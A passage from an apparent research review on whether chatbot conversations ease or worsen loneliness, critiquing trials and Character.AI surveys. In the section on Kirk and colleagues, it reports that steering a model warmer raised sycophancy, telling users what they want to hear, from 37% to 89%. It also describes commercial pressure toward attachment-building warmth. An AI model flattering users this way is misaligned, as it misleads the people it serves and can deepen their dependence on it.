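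The instructions may also have limited Replika's effect. For security, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying. This was sensible, but it discouraged people from confiding in the chatbot, the use that would matter most to Ruth. The experiment is therefore better evidence about casual chat than about self-disclosure.

The one difference between the groups was that, on days 7 and 14, the Replika users more strongly agreed that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now" (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. The chats may have made people want company, which would be good if they then found it. Or they may have reminded people of something they were missing without providing it. The social health scores didn't change, so there is no sign that people acted on the wish.

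Guingrich and Graziano also looked at anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human. Participants who wanted more connection at the start attributed more of a mind to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Participants who attributed more of a mind to it were more likely to report that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they did not show greater changes in social health. A user's belief that a chatbot has helped their friendships is therefore weak evidence that it has. Some participants even attributed a mind to the word games, and they too tended to report larger effects on their social lives. Part of the pattern may therefore come from people who give high ratings to everything.

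### Four weeks in France

The French trial is the largest and longest of these experiments. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their 12,365 participants to talk to an AI tool about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days. These participants could pick any tool, talk about anything from their day to their worries, and stop whenever they liked. The researchers never saw the conversations.

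Their *Questionnaire* asked how lonely people had felt over the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (all the time), and included the three UCLA items. It also asked how many times in the past week they had eaten lunch alone, eaten dinner alone, and met friends or relatives from outside their household. After four weeks, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier, more depressed, less satisfied with their lives, and more often alone at dinner.

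The French word for "lonely" in the first question, *seul*, also means "alone". Someone who had eaten alone more often might therefore have given a higher answer without feeling any worse about it. But this can't account for the whole result, because life satisfaction and depressed mood also got worse, and measuring them doesn't depend on the word.

The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and the effects could be very small. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) projects that about 8,000 people will finish, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 SD. A trial this large can show that AI conversations made people lonelier on average even if hardly anyone would notice the change in themselves. But the comparison includes people who were assigned to chat and rarely did, so the effect on those who chatted every day may be larger than the average.

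The plan also makes the result more credible, because the researchers set out opposing predictions before they began. They proposed that talking to AI might either help people sort out their feelings or keep them brooding, and might either support their human relationships or partly replace them. If the conversations had helped, the same questions would have shown it. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse effect when people gave up AI assistants, which makes a fluke less likely.

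The questionnaire's closest measure of having a confidant was a yes-or-no question about whether the person had anyone to count on in case of need. The plan grouped it with satisfaction with partner, family and friends. The abstract reports harm in every category of outcome but doesn't report this answer separately, so it is not evidence that anyone lost a person they could count on. Even a precise result would be hard to interpret. Very few people say they have nobody, which leaves little room for the figure to change. A yes also doesn't show that someone has a confidant. Ruth would truthfully answer yes because her neighbours would drive her to hospital if she asked, even though she hasn't told them why she might need to go.

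The cause of the harm is less clear. The comparison group had no daily task beyond noting whether it had talked to AI about personal matters, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of dwelling on one's own life every day. A third group that wrote in a diary would have helped. Li and colleagues had such a group and found no difference between chatbot and journal, but with around 100 students in each condition, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the French one may be.

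Lack of time probably doesn't explain the extra dinners alone, because a conversation could last two minutes. The chats probably made people a little less inclined to make plans, as Fréget suggested when he spoke of prolonged brooding. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by someone. That could explain why the chats failed to reduce loneliness, but not why the chatbot users became lonelier than people who had carried on as usual.

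The French participants also had not chosen to talk to AI about their lives. People who do choose to may benefit more, or may have fewer dinners with friends to lose. The researchers planned to compare the effects by how lonely participants were and whether they were in a couple, but not by whether they had someone to count on.

### How a chatbot can bring relief every day and no gain after a month

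The experiments measured loneliness over different periods, and this explains much of the apparent conflict between them.

| Experiment | Length | What people rated | Result for the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | How they felt at that moment | Less lonely after the chat, by about 0.25 to 0.30 SD |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | How they felt before and after each chat | Less lonely after each chat, by about 0.20 SD |
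| Li and colleagues | 14 days | Their loneliness the day after the two weeks ended | No better than one sentence a day in a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | How often they felt lonely | No significant difference from word games |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | The past two weeks | Lonelier than people who carried on as usual |

Suppose Ruth talks to a chatbot every evening, and each chat lowers her loneliness by 6 points out of 100, as in the week-long experiment. If the relief lasts an hour and she is awake for 16, her average loneliness over the day falls by 6 ÷ 16, or less than half a point. Even if it lasts four hours, the average falls by only 1.5 points, or about 0.05 SD. Researchers would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small, about the size of the French trial. An experiment with 80 or 100 people in each group would not detect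 it, even if every chat relieved loneliness for those four hours.

People don't calculate an average when they fill in a questionnaire, so this is only a rough guide. But the results for the students who texted Sam fit it well. Their mood was less negative after the chats, but at the end they were no less lonely than the journal group, so the same people, using the same chatbot, felt relief without a lasting gain.

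For Ruth to end up lonelier, the chats would also have to make the rest of her week lonelier. Suppose seven chats each take 6 points off her loneliness for an hour, but because of them she doesn't arrange a dinner with a friend that would have taken off 20 points for three hours. She gains 7 × 6 = 42 point-hours of relief and loses 20 × 3 = 60. The numbers are invented, but in a case like this she could be right that every chat helped and still be worse off. She would also find the loss hard to notice, because she would remember the chats but not the dinner that never took place.

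The results might differ partly because the researchers studied different people and different chatbots. Jessie had instructions to be caring, while the French participants used whatever chatbot they liked, and a cold assistant gave De Freitas's participants only about a quarter of the relief that Jessie did. But Sam was designed to be at least as supportive as Jessie and still did no better than a journal, so a warmer chatbot would probably not have been enough to reverse the French result.

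The French questionnaire could detect a missed dinner, but not whether Ruth kept quiet about the lump at dinner because she had already told ChatGPT about it.

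## Experiments that change the chatbot or take it away

Comparing a chatbot with a journal or a word game is of limited use to the company that runs it, because the company isn't going to replace its product with either. It has to decide whether the chatbot should speak aloud, make jokes, remember last week's conversations or claim to have feelings. Researchers can help by giving different people different versions of the same chatbot. The company also needs to know how the chatbot affects people who already use it, and the most direct way to find out is to take it away from some of them for a while.

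Each design can miss something the other would reveal. An experiment that compares only versions of a chatbot will find no difference if every version makes people equally lonely. Taking the chatbot away could reveal that harm, but not which feature caused it.

### Voice, text and topic

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied how people talked to a chatbot and what they talked about. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks. Some participants typed, some spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and some spoke to one with a more engaging voice. Within each group, some had personal conversations, some had impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

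In the paper's revised version, from October 2025, neither the mode nor the type of conversation made a significant difference. An early version, from March 2025, had stressed that people were less lonely on average at the end of the trial, especially after using the engaging voice. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the average fall can't be attributed to the chatbot. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell among people who only reported how lonely they were.

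More attention went to the finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Although this came from a randomized trial, it is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, but not how long to do so each day, so heavy users may have differed from light users in other ways. Suppose Ruth had been assigned to type and had received her diagnosis in the second week. The diagnosis would probably have led her to type for longer and left her lonelier at the end.

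Researchers can partly solve this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. The adjustment doesn't help with Ruth, whose trouble began later. It is also imperfect for everyone else, because two people with the same questionnaire score may not be equally lonely, and the lonelier one may chat more.

To find out whether heavier use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign how many minutes people spend chatting. Fréget and colleagues came closer in the French trial by randomly choosing whom to ask to have personal conversations at all. The correlation may be useful to a company even if chatting causes no harm, because a sharp rise in someone's use could mean something has gone wrong in their life.

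People in the trial also used the chatbot lightly, averaging a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The man in the new city who chats for three hours a day is far outside that range.

### Turning warmth up and down

Fang and colleagues changed features that a user would notice immediately. Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, changed how strongly the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship, a quality that is harder to define. A chatbot that does this a lot makes jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows a personal interest in them. One that does it very little is formal and keeps to the task.

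They controlled this behaviour with a technique called steering. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved one, and used them to calculate a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved replies more likely. Adding half of it has a weaker effect. The trial used five steering settings, from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the warmest).

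Telling the chatbot to be warm or cold would have been easier, but users can override those instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary experiment, 297 people also found the chatbot steadily warmer as the researchers increased the steering, with little loss of coherence.

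The dial also changed the model's rate of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In tests without human participants, the rate rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm chatbots were probably also more sycophantic. The trial can't show how people would respond to a chatbot that, like a good confidant, is warm and can disagree.

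The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to discussing personal matters or debating government policy, and to a chatbot that could or could not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later, bringing the total to 3,534. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence.

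### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but a person may check a phone every few minutes and enjoy very little of what is on it. In severe addictions, people keep pursuing something that gives them less and less pleasure and harms them.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly through what they called separation distress, a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

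| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, on average | How ratings changed over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap did not change significantly |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell at all settings, slightly faster at warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose at all settings, slightly faster at warmer ones |

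People found the warm chatbots more engaging at first, but came to like them less over time and the cold ones more. They liked the +0.5 setting best. At +1, they liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because too many claims of feelings and experiences seem false or intrusive.

The fall in feeling understood matters most for whether a chatbot can become something like a confidant. The researchers measured this feeling by combining ratings of how connected people felt to the chatbot, how aware it seemed of their thoughts and feelings, and how well it understood them. The combined rating fell by 1.7 points a week, or about five points between the first week and the last. In Reis and Shaver's model, closeness builds up over many conversations in which a person feels understood, but people in this study felt less understood as they had more conversations. Those with warm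 chatbots still felt better understood on average than those with cold ones.

Poor memory doesn't seem to explain the decline. People whose chatbot could remember earlier conversations noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 among the others, but memory made little difference to most of the results. People may instead have begun to recognize sympathetic phrases that the chatbot repeated. It ran on Llama 3.1, a much weaker model than today's best, so a current one might seem perceptive for longer.

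Over the same four weeks, people became sadder about the conversations ending. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people earned nothing for the extra time a goodbye took, yet 44% chose to say one. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had only one session. However, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so this test supports the idea that warmth creates attachment less than the weekly ratings do.

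Warm chatbots also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship in the future by 5.8 points out of 100. Discussing personal matters instead of politics increased it by 7.5 points. Neither difference was significant a month after a single session.

The researchers grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting had each risen or fallen during the month, to see whether the two diverged within the same person.

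| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

They describe the 23% as showing signals of dependency. That label is too strong for many of them, because a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to put someone in this group. The last weekly survey came just as everyone was losing the chatbot, which would have increased sadness in all groups. People may also have been sorry that the paid study was ending, since 93% said they enjoyed it.

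The comparison between versions is more convincing because everyone faced the same ending. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of falling liking and rising sadness. Comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one gives one more person for every 11. Discussing personal matters with a warm chatbot is much closer to how people use AI companions.

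Personal conversations also changed how willing people were to confide in the chatbot. People who discussed personal matters felt more comfortable sharing private thoughts with it than people who debated policy, by about 4 points out of 100 in the first week and 9 points by the fourth. Those who discussed personal matters also relied on it more, meaning they wished they could consult it between sessions or acted on what it had told them. If Ruth followed this pattern, she would find it easier each week to tell the chatbot about her fears, even as she felt less understood by it.

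### Higher ratings and no better health

Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social networks. Kirk and colleagues reduced the 23 questions to two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Participants who used warm chatbots did no better on either score than those who used cold ones. The difference was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out anything beyond a small effect in either direction.

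People with warm chatbots felt slightly better straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank over the month. De Freitas and colleagues had attributed most of Jessie's advantage over a colder chatbot to users feeling heard. In the British trial, warmth again made people feel more understood, by a clear margin and for weeks, but it did not improve their health. Feeling heard by a chatbot may therefore improve people's mood for a few hours without any lasting benefit.

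This part of the trial compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general have no benefit. The closest it has to a group without a chatbot is the group that had a single session. Four weeks of personal conversations left people's emotional health about the same as one session did (a difference of 0.01 SD). That fits the Canadian trial described by UBC, in which a supportive chatbot did no better than a journal. But the two groups in the British trial might have differed to begin with.

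The most surprising result is that people who talked about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (0.06 SD). This bears on the French trial, where dwelling on one's own life every day might have caused the harm. In the British trial, both groups talked to the same chatbots on the same schedule and only the topic differed, so the result gives some support to the idea that daily talk about one's troubles can prolong brooding. But compared with a single session, the people who debated policy had improved and the people who discussed their lives had not got worse. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic, but an effect this small would have been very hard to detect in a trial of their size.

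The researchers missed a chance to measure emotional isolation separately. They asked about confidants before and after a month of daily conversations with a chatbot, using the two questions about private matters in the six-item Lubben scale. But they combined the answers with those about contacts, practical help and loneliness, so the social health score could stay the same while some people lost a confidant and gained acquaintances. Anyone with the original answers could check whether this happened.

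The ratings give developers an incentive to make chatbots warmer. Companies often train chatbots on which replies people prefer in short conversations, and a warm chatbot's advantage is greatest in the first session. A company that tested only first sessions would conclude that users wanted more warmth, and would miss that the appeal fades and that the warmth has no health benefit.

Chatbots became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released in that period on 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the researchers' own model would have been at a setting of 0.28, a little over halfway from the ordinary model to the setting that people liked best and became most attached to. Because the ratings came from another AI model and stop in 2025,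 they are better evidence of the trend's direction than of how warm chatbots are now. If companies kept making chatbots warmer for as long as users preferred it, they would end up near the setting that created the most attachment. Users liked the +1 setting less, which suggests that companies would have little commercial reason to go much further.

Most people saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but the warm settings moved their ratings 14 points out of 100 towards "friend". After a month, people with warm chatbots were also 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. This matters for displacement because people are more likely to feel that they have "told someone" if they think someone was there.

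### Two weeks without AI

In the spring and summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to take either a two-week or a one-day break from AI assistants. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and could also detect messages that people sent to ChatGPT from another device. The one-day break meant that both groups gave something up, which should have made their expectations more alike than if one group had carried on as normal.

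Unlike experiments that give people a chatbot for the first time, this kind studies habits that people have already formed. It will also still be possible when almost everyone uses AI and few new users are left to recruit. Researchers borrowed the approach from studies of social media, in which people who gave up a platform spent more time on offline social activities and reported greater wellbeing.

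People who took the longer break reported less loneliness (0.10 SD on the UCLA scale), more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent contact in person (0.18 SD). In short daily surveys, they also reported interacting with more people than the comparison group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socializing was not significant, but it also grew from day to day. They did not spend less time working. Neither their mood nor their general wellbeing improved significantly, so the benefit seems to have been confined to their social lives.

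Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had taken the longer one were still less lonely, now by 0.16 SD. It would be odd for the effect to grow after the break, and the difference between 0.10 and 0.16 could easily be chance. But the effect could plausibly last, because people in the longer-break group said they were still using AI less than the others, and some may have kept up the habit of asking other people for things. The usage records that participants chose to share also showed lower use in this group, though the differences were not significant.

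The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. If AI displaces human contact mainly by taking up time, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping. The result fits better with a gradual change in habits, in which people stop thinking of a colleague or a cousin as the person to ask.

### Expectations, payment and dropout

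Participants knew they had given up ChatGPT for two weeks. They may have guessed that the researchers expected them to become more sociable, and they answered repeated survey questions about loneliness. Some may have made an effort to see friends because they were in a study about life without AI. That would be a real change, but a less noticeable reduction in AI use would not produce it.

Two results suggest that participants' expectations are not the whole explanation. Mood and wellbeing did not change significantly, although people who wanted to report an improvement could have said they felt happier. The difference in daily contacts also grew over two weeks, when it should have appeared at once if people had decided at the start to give the answers the researchers wanted. Neither argument is decisive, because a participant might expect a break from AI to help their social life and nothing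 else.

On top of a fee for the surveys, people earned $80 for completing the two-week break but only $5.71 for the one-day break. The extra money might have cheered people up or paid for a dinner with friends, though cheering them up is less likely because mood did not change. A fairer comparison would pay the other group the same amount to give up something unrelated to AI or socializing, such as online shopping.

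The money probably also affected who stayed. By the end of the break, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who had less to gain by staying. Dropout could create a false benefit if the people who left the two-week group were those who became lonelier without AI. This alone would explain the result only if their loneliness had risen by roughly 0.7 SD relative to those who stayed, which is a large difference to develop in two weeks. A smaller difference would be enough if the people who left the one-day group had also been growing less lonely, but it is hard to see why they would have been. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in two ways and got similar results. The follow-up results are less reliable because about a quarter of the two-week group and a third of the one-day group were missing by then.

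Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 19% used AI at some point despite agreeing not to. This would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a complete break.

A more basic reason for caution is that Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of about 0.3 SD but found one a third that size. When a study is barely able to detect an effect, estimates that reach significance tend to be too high. They also replaced their preregistered analysis with one that used all the surveys, although the original method gave a similar estimate. The evidence best supports a small benefit, and the French result makes that more credible, but the estimate of 0.10 SD could change considerably in a larger trial.

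OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is not one the company would have hoped for.

### Lost small talk and lost confiding

During the break, participants probably regained everyday contact more than confiding, because most of them used AI for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, and a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

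About 42% of participants described better social interactions during the break, about as many noticed little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. Almost a fifth said they had sought out more interaction. Only 8% specifically mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention during conversations. Asking people for help therefore illustrates how AI might displace contact, but it was probably not the only cause of the reported improvements.

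If everyday contact alone reduces loneliness, then counting contacts is more useful than Ruth's case suggests. The UCLA scale would detect this kind of improvement even if nobody had gained a confidant. But Zhao and colleagues found signs that the quality of contact mattered too. They tested whether changes after one week could account for loneliness at the end. Greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for about 0.05 SD of the fall in loneliness, and more time spent socializing for about 0.03 SD. Both estimates are very uncertain, and people who feel less lonely may also rate their interactions more favourably.

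Small talk can also lead people to confide in each other. If Ruth asks the woman in the finance office for help with a spreadsheet, Ruth may learn that the woman has had breast cancer. If ChatGPT fixes the spreadsheet instead, they have no reason to talk that day. A chatbot could therefore keep someone from finding a confidant even if that person never confides in it.

The trial's data might show whether this happens. Its measure of social support was based on the Lubben scale, which Kirk and colleagues also used, and the score rose during the break. As in the British trial, the published total doesn't show whether people had gained confidants, but the answers to the individual questions would.

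### Taking away a companion

The trial is much less informative about people who rely on AI for company, because participants had to be willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Someone who confided in a chatbot every night, and for whom giving it up would matter most, might well have refused.

In a study of such people, a short break could also give a misleading result. Suppose Ruth used to confide in her sister, gradually stopped after she began talking to a chatbot, and now confides only in the chatbot. If researchers took it away for two weeks, she would have nobody to confide in, and her loneliness would probably rise. The chatbot would seem to have been helping her, even if it had led her to stop confiding in her sister. She might need months to start phoning her sister again. A short break could also hide a real benefit, because a person might cope well for two weeks knowing that the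 chatbot will be back.

Losing a companion can itself be painful. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of users distressed when a companion app shut down or changed its behaviour. An experimenter who measured loneliness just after removing a companion would record that distress along with any effect of the missing conversations. Repeated measurements over several months would help separate the two, because the shock of the loss should fade and leave any lasting need for someone to talk to.

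Cutting off a frightened woman from the only place where she talks about her cancer is also harder to justify ethically than paying an office worker to write her own emails for two weeks. For people like Ruth, it would be safer to leave the chatbot in place and vary what it does. One version could comfort her, and another could comfort her and then ask whether there is anyone she would like to tell.

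## Surveys that follow people who use AI for company

People who confide in a chatbot every night may refuse to give it up for an experiment, but many will fill in a questionnaire about it. Surveys can therefore include users whom the trials miss, and follow them for a year instead of a month. However, people in surveys decide for themselves how much to chat, and whatever makes them chat more may also make them lonely.

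### A year of surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults four times over 12 months. Both also worked on the trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), half of the 2,149 participants were British, the rest were American, Canadian or Australian, and their average age was 40. Each time, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, including asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

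Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over those four months, and with a broader measure of how socially connected they felt.

| | Feeling emotionally isolated | Broader social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse four months later? | Yes | Not significantly |

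Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use had a small effect on later emotional isolation, and that isolation had a similarly small effect on later use. The top row of the table is what we would expect from compensation. The bottom row is compatible with displacement, although people can become lonelier without seeing others less or confiding in them less.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who do not commit to one analysis in advance can try several, which makes them more likely to find a link by chance.

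These surveys also measure emotional isolation as a feeling, rather than as the lack of a confidant. A woman whose best friend has moved to Australia might feel cut off even if she still tells that friend everything.

### Why the two measures disagreed

The evidence is weak that chatbots make people more emotionally isolated while leaving the rest of their social lives intact, a pattern that would strongly support separating confidants from contacts. The effect on emotional isolation was significant and the effect on social connection was not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. The effect on social connection might be only slightly smaller, or equally large but less certain. Researchers would have to compare the two effects directly to show a difference.

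Dunn gives a simpler explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says feelings of emotional isolation shift more easily than social connection, which is closer to a stable self-image. Ruth's answer about how isolated she has felt could change completely between January and May. But her sense of having a place in her town took decades to form, so a few months of chatting would hardly alter it.

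The broader measure could still change. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later. But a breakup is a far bigger event than a few extra conversations with ChatGPT, so the measure could miss any effect of those conversations.

Random error in the single question is a less convincing explanation, because it usually makes a link harder to detect instead of creating one. A long spell of low mood is more worrying because it could create a link. Someone who is low from March to October may report more chatting in May and more isolation in September, even if the chatting had no effect on their isolation.

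Researchers could test the two explanations by asking about both company and confiding, each with a quick question about recent months and a longer, more stable scale. If chatbots mainly reduce confiding, both confiding measures should get worse and both company measures should hold steady. If some measures just change more easily than others, the two quick questions should get worse and the two scales should not. Until someone does this, Dunn's explanation is the safer one.

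### Loneliness that comes first

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* quotes someone who describes spending a lot of time alone and "turning more and more to [ChatGPT]". A survey that asked everyone once would record this person as a lonely chatbot user, and a careless reader might blame the chatbot for the loneliness. Folk and Dunn found the same sequence on both of their measures. Chatbot users should therefore tend to be lonelier than other people in surveys, even if chatbots are harmless.

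Surveying the same people repeatedly helps researchers test whether chatting with AI leads to isolation, because isolation in September can't have caused chatting in May. But something else could still cause both. For example, an illness might lead someone to ask ChatGPT for advice in May and leave them feeling cut off from everyone by September.

Folk warned against calling the pattern a "spiral" for this reason. The researchers asked about major life events, such as moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. People who had been through one did not later use chatbots more, so those events are unlikely to explain the result. A worry that builds up slowly is harder to record because it doesn't start on a particular date.

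Lasting differences between people can also create a false link between chatbot use and loneliness. Shy people, for example, might chat with bots more and feel lonelier every year. A within-person analysis deals with this by testing whether people who chat more than usual for them later feel lonelier than usual. Shyness can't easily explain such a link, because these people were just as shy before. Folk and Dunn report that increases in use predicted increases in isolation, which makes a fixed trait a less likely explanation than in a one-off survey.

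*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times over a short period. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a within-person analysis, which looks at changes in each student over time and needs a lot of data, but the calculation did not converge on an answer. Their results may therefore show only that students who tend to feel supported, by chatbots or by anyone else, also tend to be less lonely.

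### Counting confidants among Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Their survey comes closest to measuring emotional isolation, though they describe the relevant measure as the size of a person's close social network. They kept only two of the six Lubben questions, which ask how many relatives and how many friends a person feels at ease with and can talk to about private matters, so the score reflects how many confidants a person has. The typical score was 6 out of 12, which a person with two confidants in the family and two among friends would get.

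Respondents also answered the same question about chatbots. The average was about two, almost exactly the same as for relatives and for friends. Everyone in the survey had used at least three of the service's chatbots, so this isn't typical of people in general. Still, if a survey question about confidants doesn't specify that they must be human, some people will count their chatbots.

On average, 12% of people used chatbots mainly for companionship, and the share was about three percentage points higher among people with one standard deviation fewer confidants. People with fewer confidants were also more willing to disclose personal things to chatbots. Both findings fit compensation, but the link with companionship use was weak. Number of confidants, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether people gave companionship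 as their main purpose. Single people were slightly less likely to give it than people with partners, the opposite of the pattern expected under compensation.

The result also depends on what counts as companionship. Only 12% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. When Zhang and colleagues measured companionship by the descriptions or the chat histories instead of the stated purpose, people with fewer confidants were no longer significantly more likely to use chatbots for company.

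### Lower well-being and what people disclosed

Users who said companionship was their main purpose for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point measure of well-being than other users who were equally involved with chatbots. The gap was also significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or chat histories. The well-being score averaged six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and having people who give support, so it can't show which of these was lower.

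In a separate analysis that included the number of confidants but not how involved people were with chatbots, the gap was only 0.22 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. But companionship users had fewer confidants on average, and people with fewer confidants had lower well-being whatever they used chatbots for. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to companionship users having fewer confidants rather than to their use of chatbots.

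Among companionship users, those who were one standard deviation more willing to disclose had well-being about 0.3 points lower, while among everyone else, greater willingness to disclose went with slightly higher well-being. This pattern was clear when people classified their own use, but not significant when the researchers relied on people's descriptions of it.

The chat histories suggest that reverse causation is a serious possibility. Of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". People who write such things were probably unhappy before they opened the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't separate this explanation from harm caused by the chatbot.

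For Ruth, the comparison that would matter most is between two people who have the same trouble and no confidant, only one of whom tells a chatbot. The researchers could not make this comparison from the survey, because they know what people disclosed only if those people told a chatbot and then shared the conversation.

### Does a companion make up for missing confidants?

If a chatbot could stand in for a confidant, having few confidants should harm people less when they use chatbots for company. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found no evidence for it. The link between number of confidants and well-being was about equally strong whether or not people used chatbots mainly for companionship (a difference of 0.07, p = 0.51). A further test favoured the model with no difference by about 6.5 to 1.

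The estimate is imprecise because only around 130 people had chosen companionship as their main purpose. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28. For comparison, having one standard deviation more confidants was associated with about half a point more well-being. A moderate difference in either direction is therefore still possible, but the survey provides no evidence that companions make up for missing confidants or that they especially harm people who lack them.

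In the study's published figures, being one standard deviation more involved with chatbots went with well-being 0.25 points higher on average. The difference was 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 points for people with few confidants (one standard deviation below average) and 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14 points for people with many. Stanford HAI reported the opposite in its news coverage, writing that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being. The headline was about vulnerable users becoming lonelier.

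Zhang and colleagues also describe this pattern differently, writing that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human relationships, because confidants made less difference to the well-being of intense users. Both descriptions are based on the same number, so the survey can't show which is right. The measure of intensity also included a statement about being proud to tell people about using chatbots, which happy people may be more inclined to agree with.

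Heavy users looked happier than light users, except among people who used chatbots mainly for company, where both groups had about the same well-being. A fairer headline would have included this exception.

### A year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person on an average day. Users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spending less time with people in person is the main reason more involved users had lower well-being.

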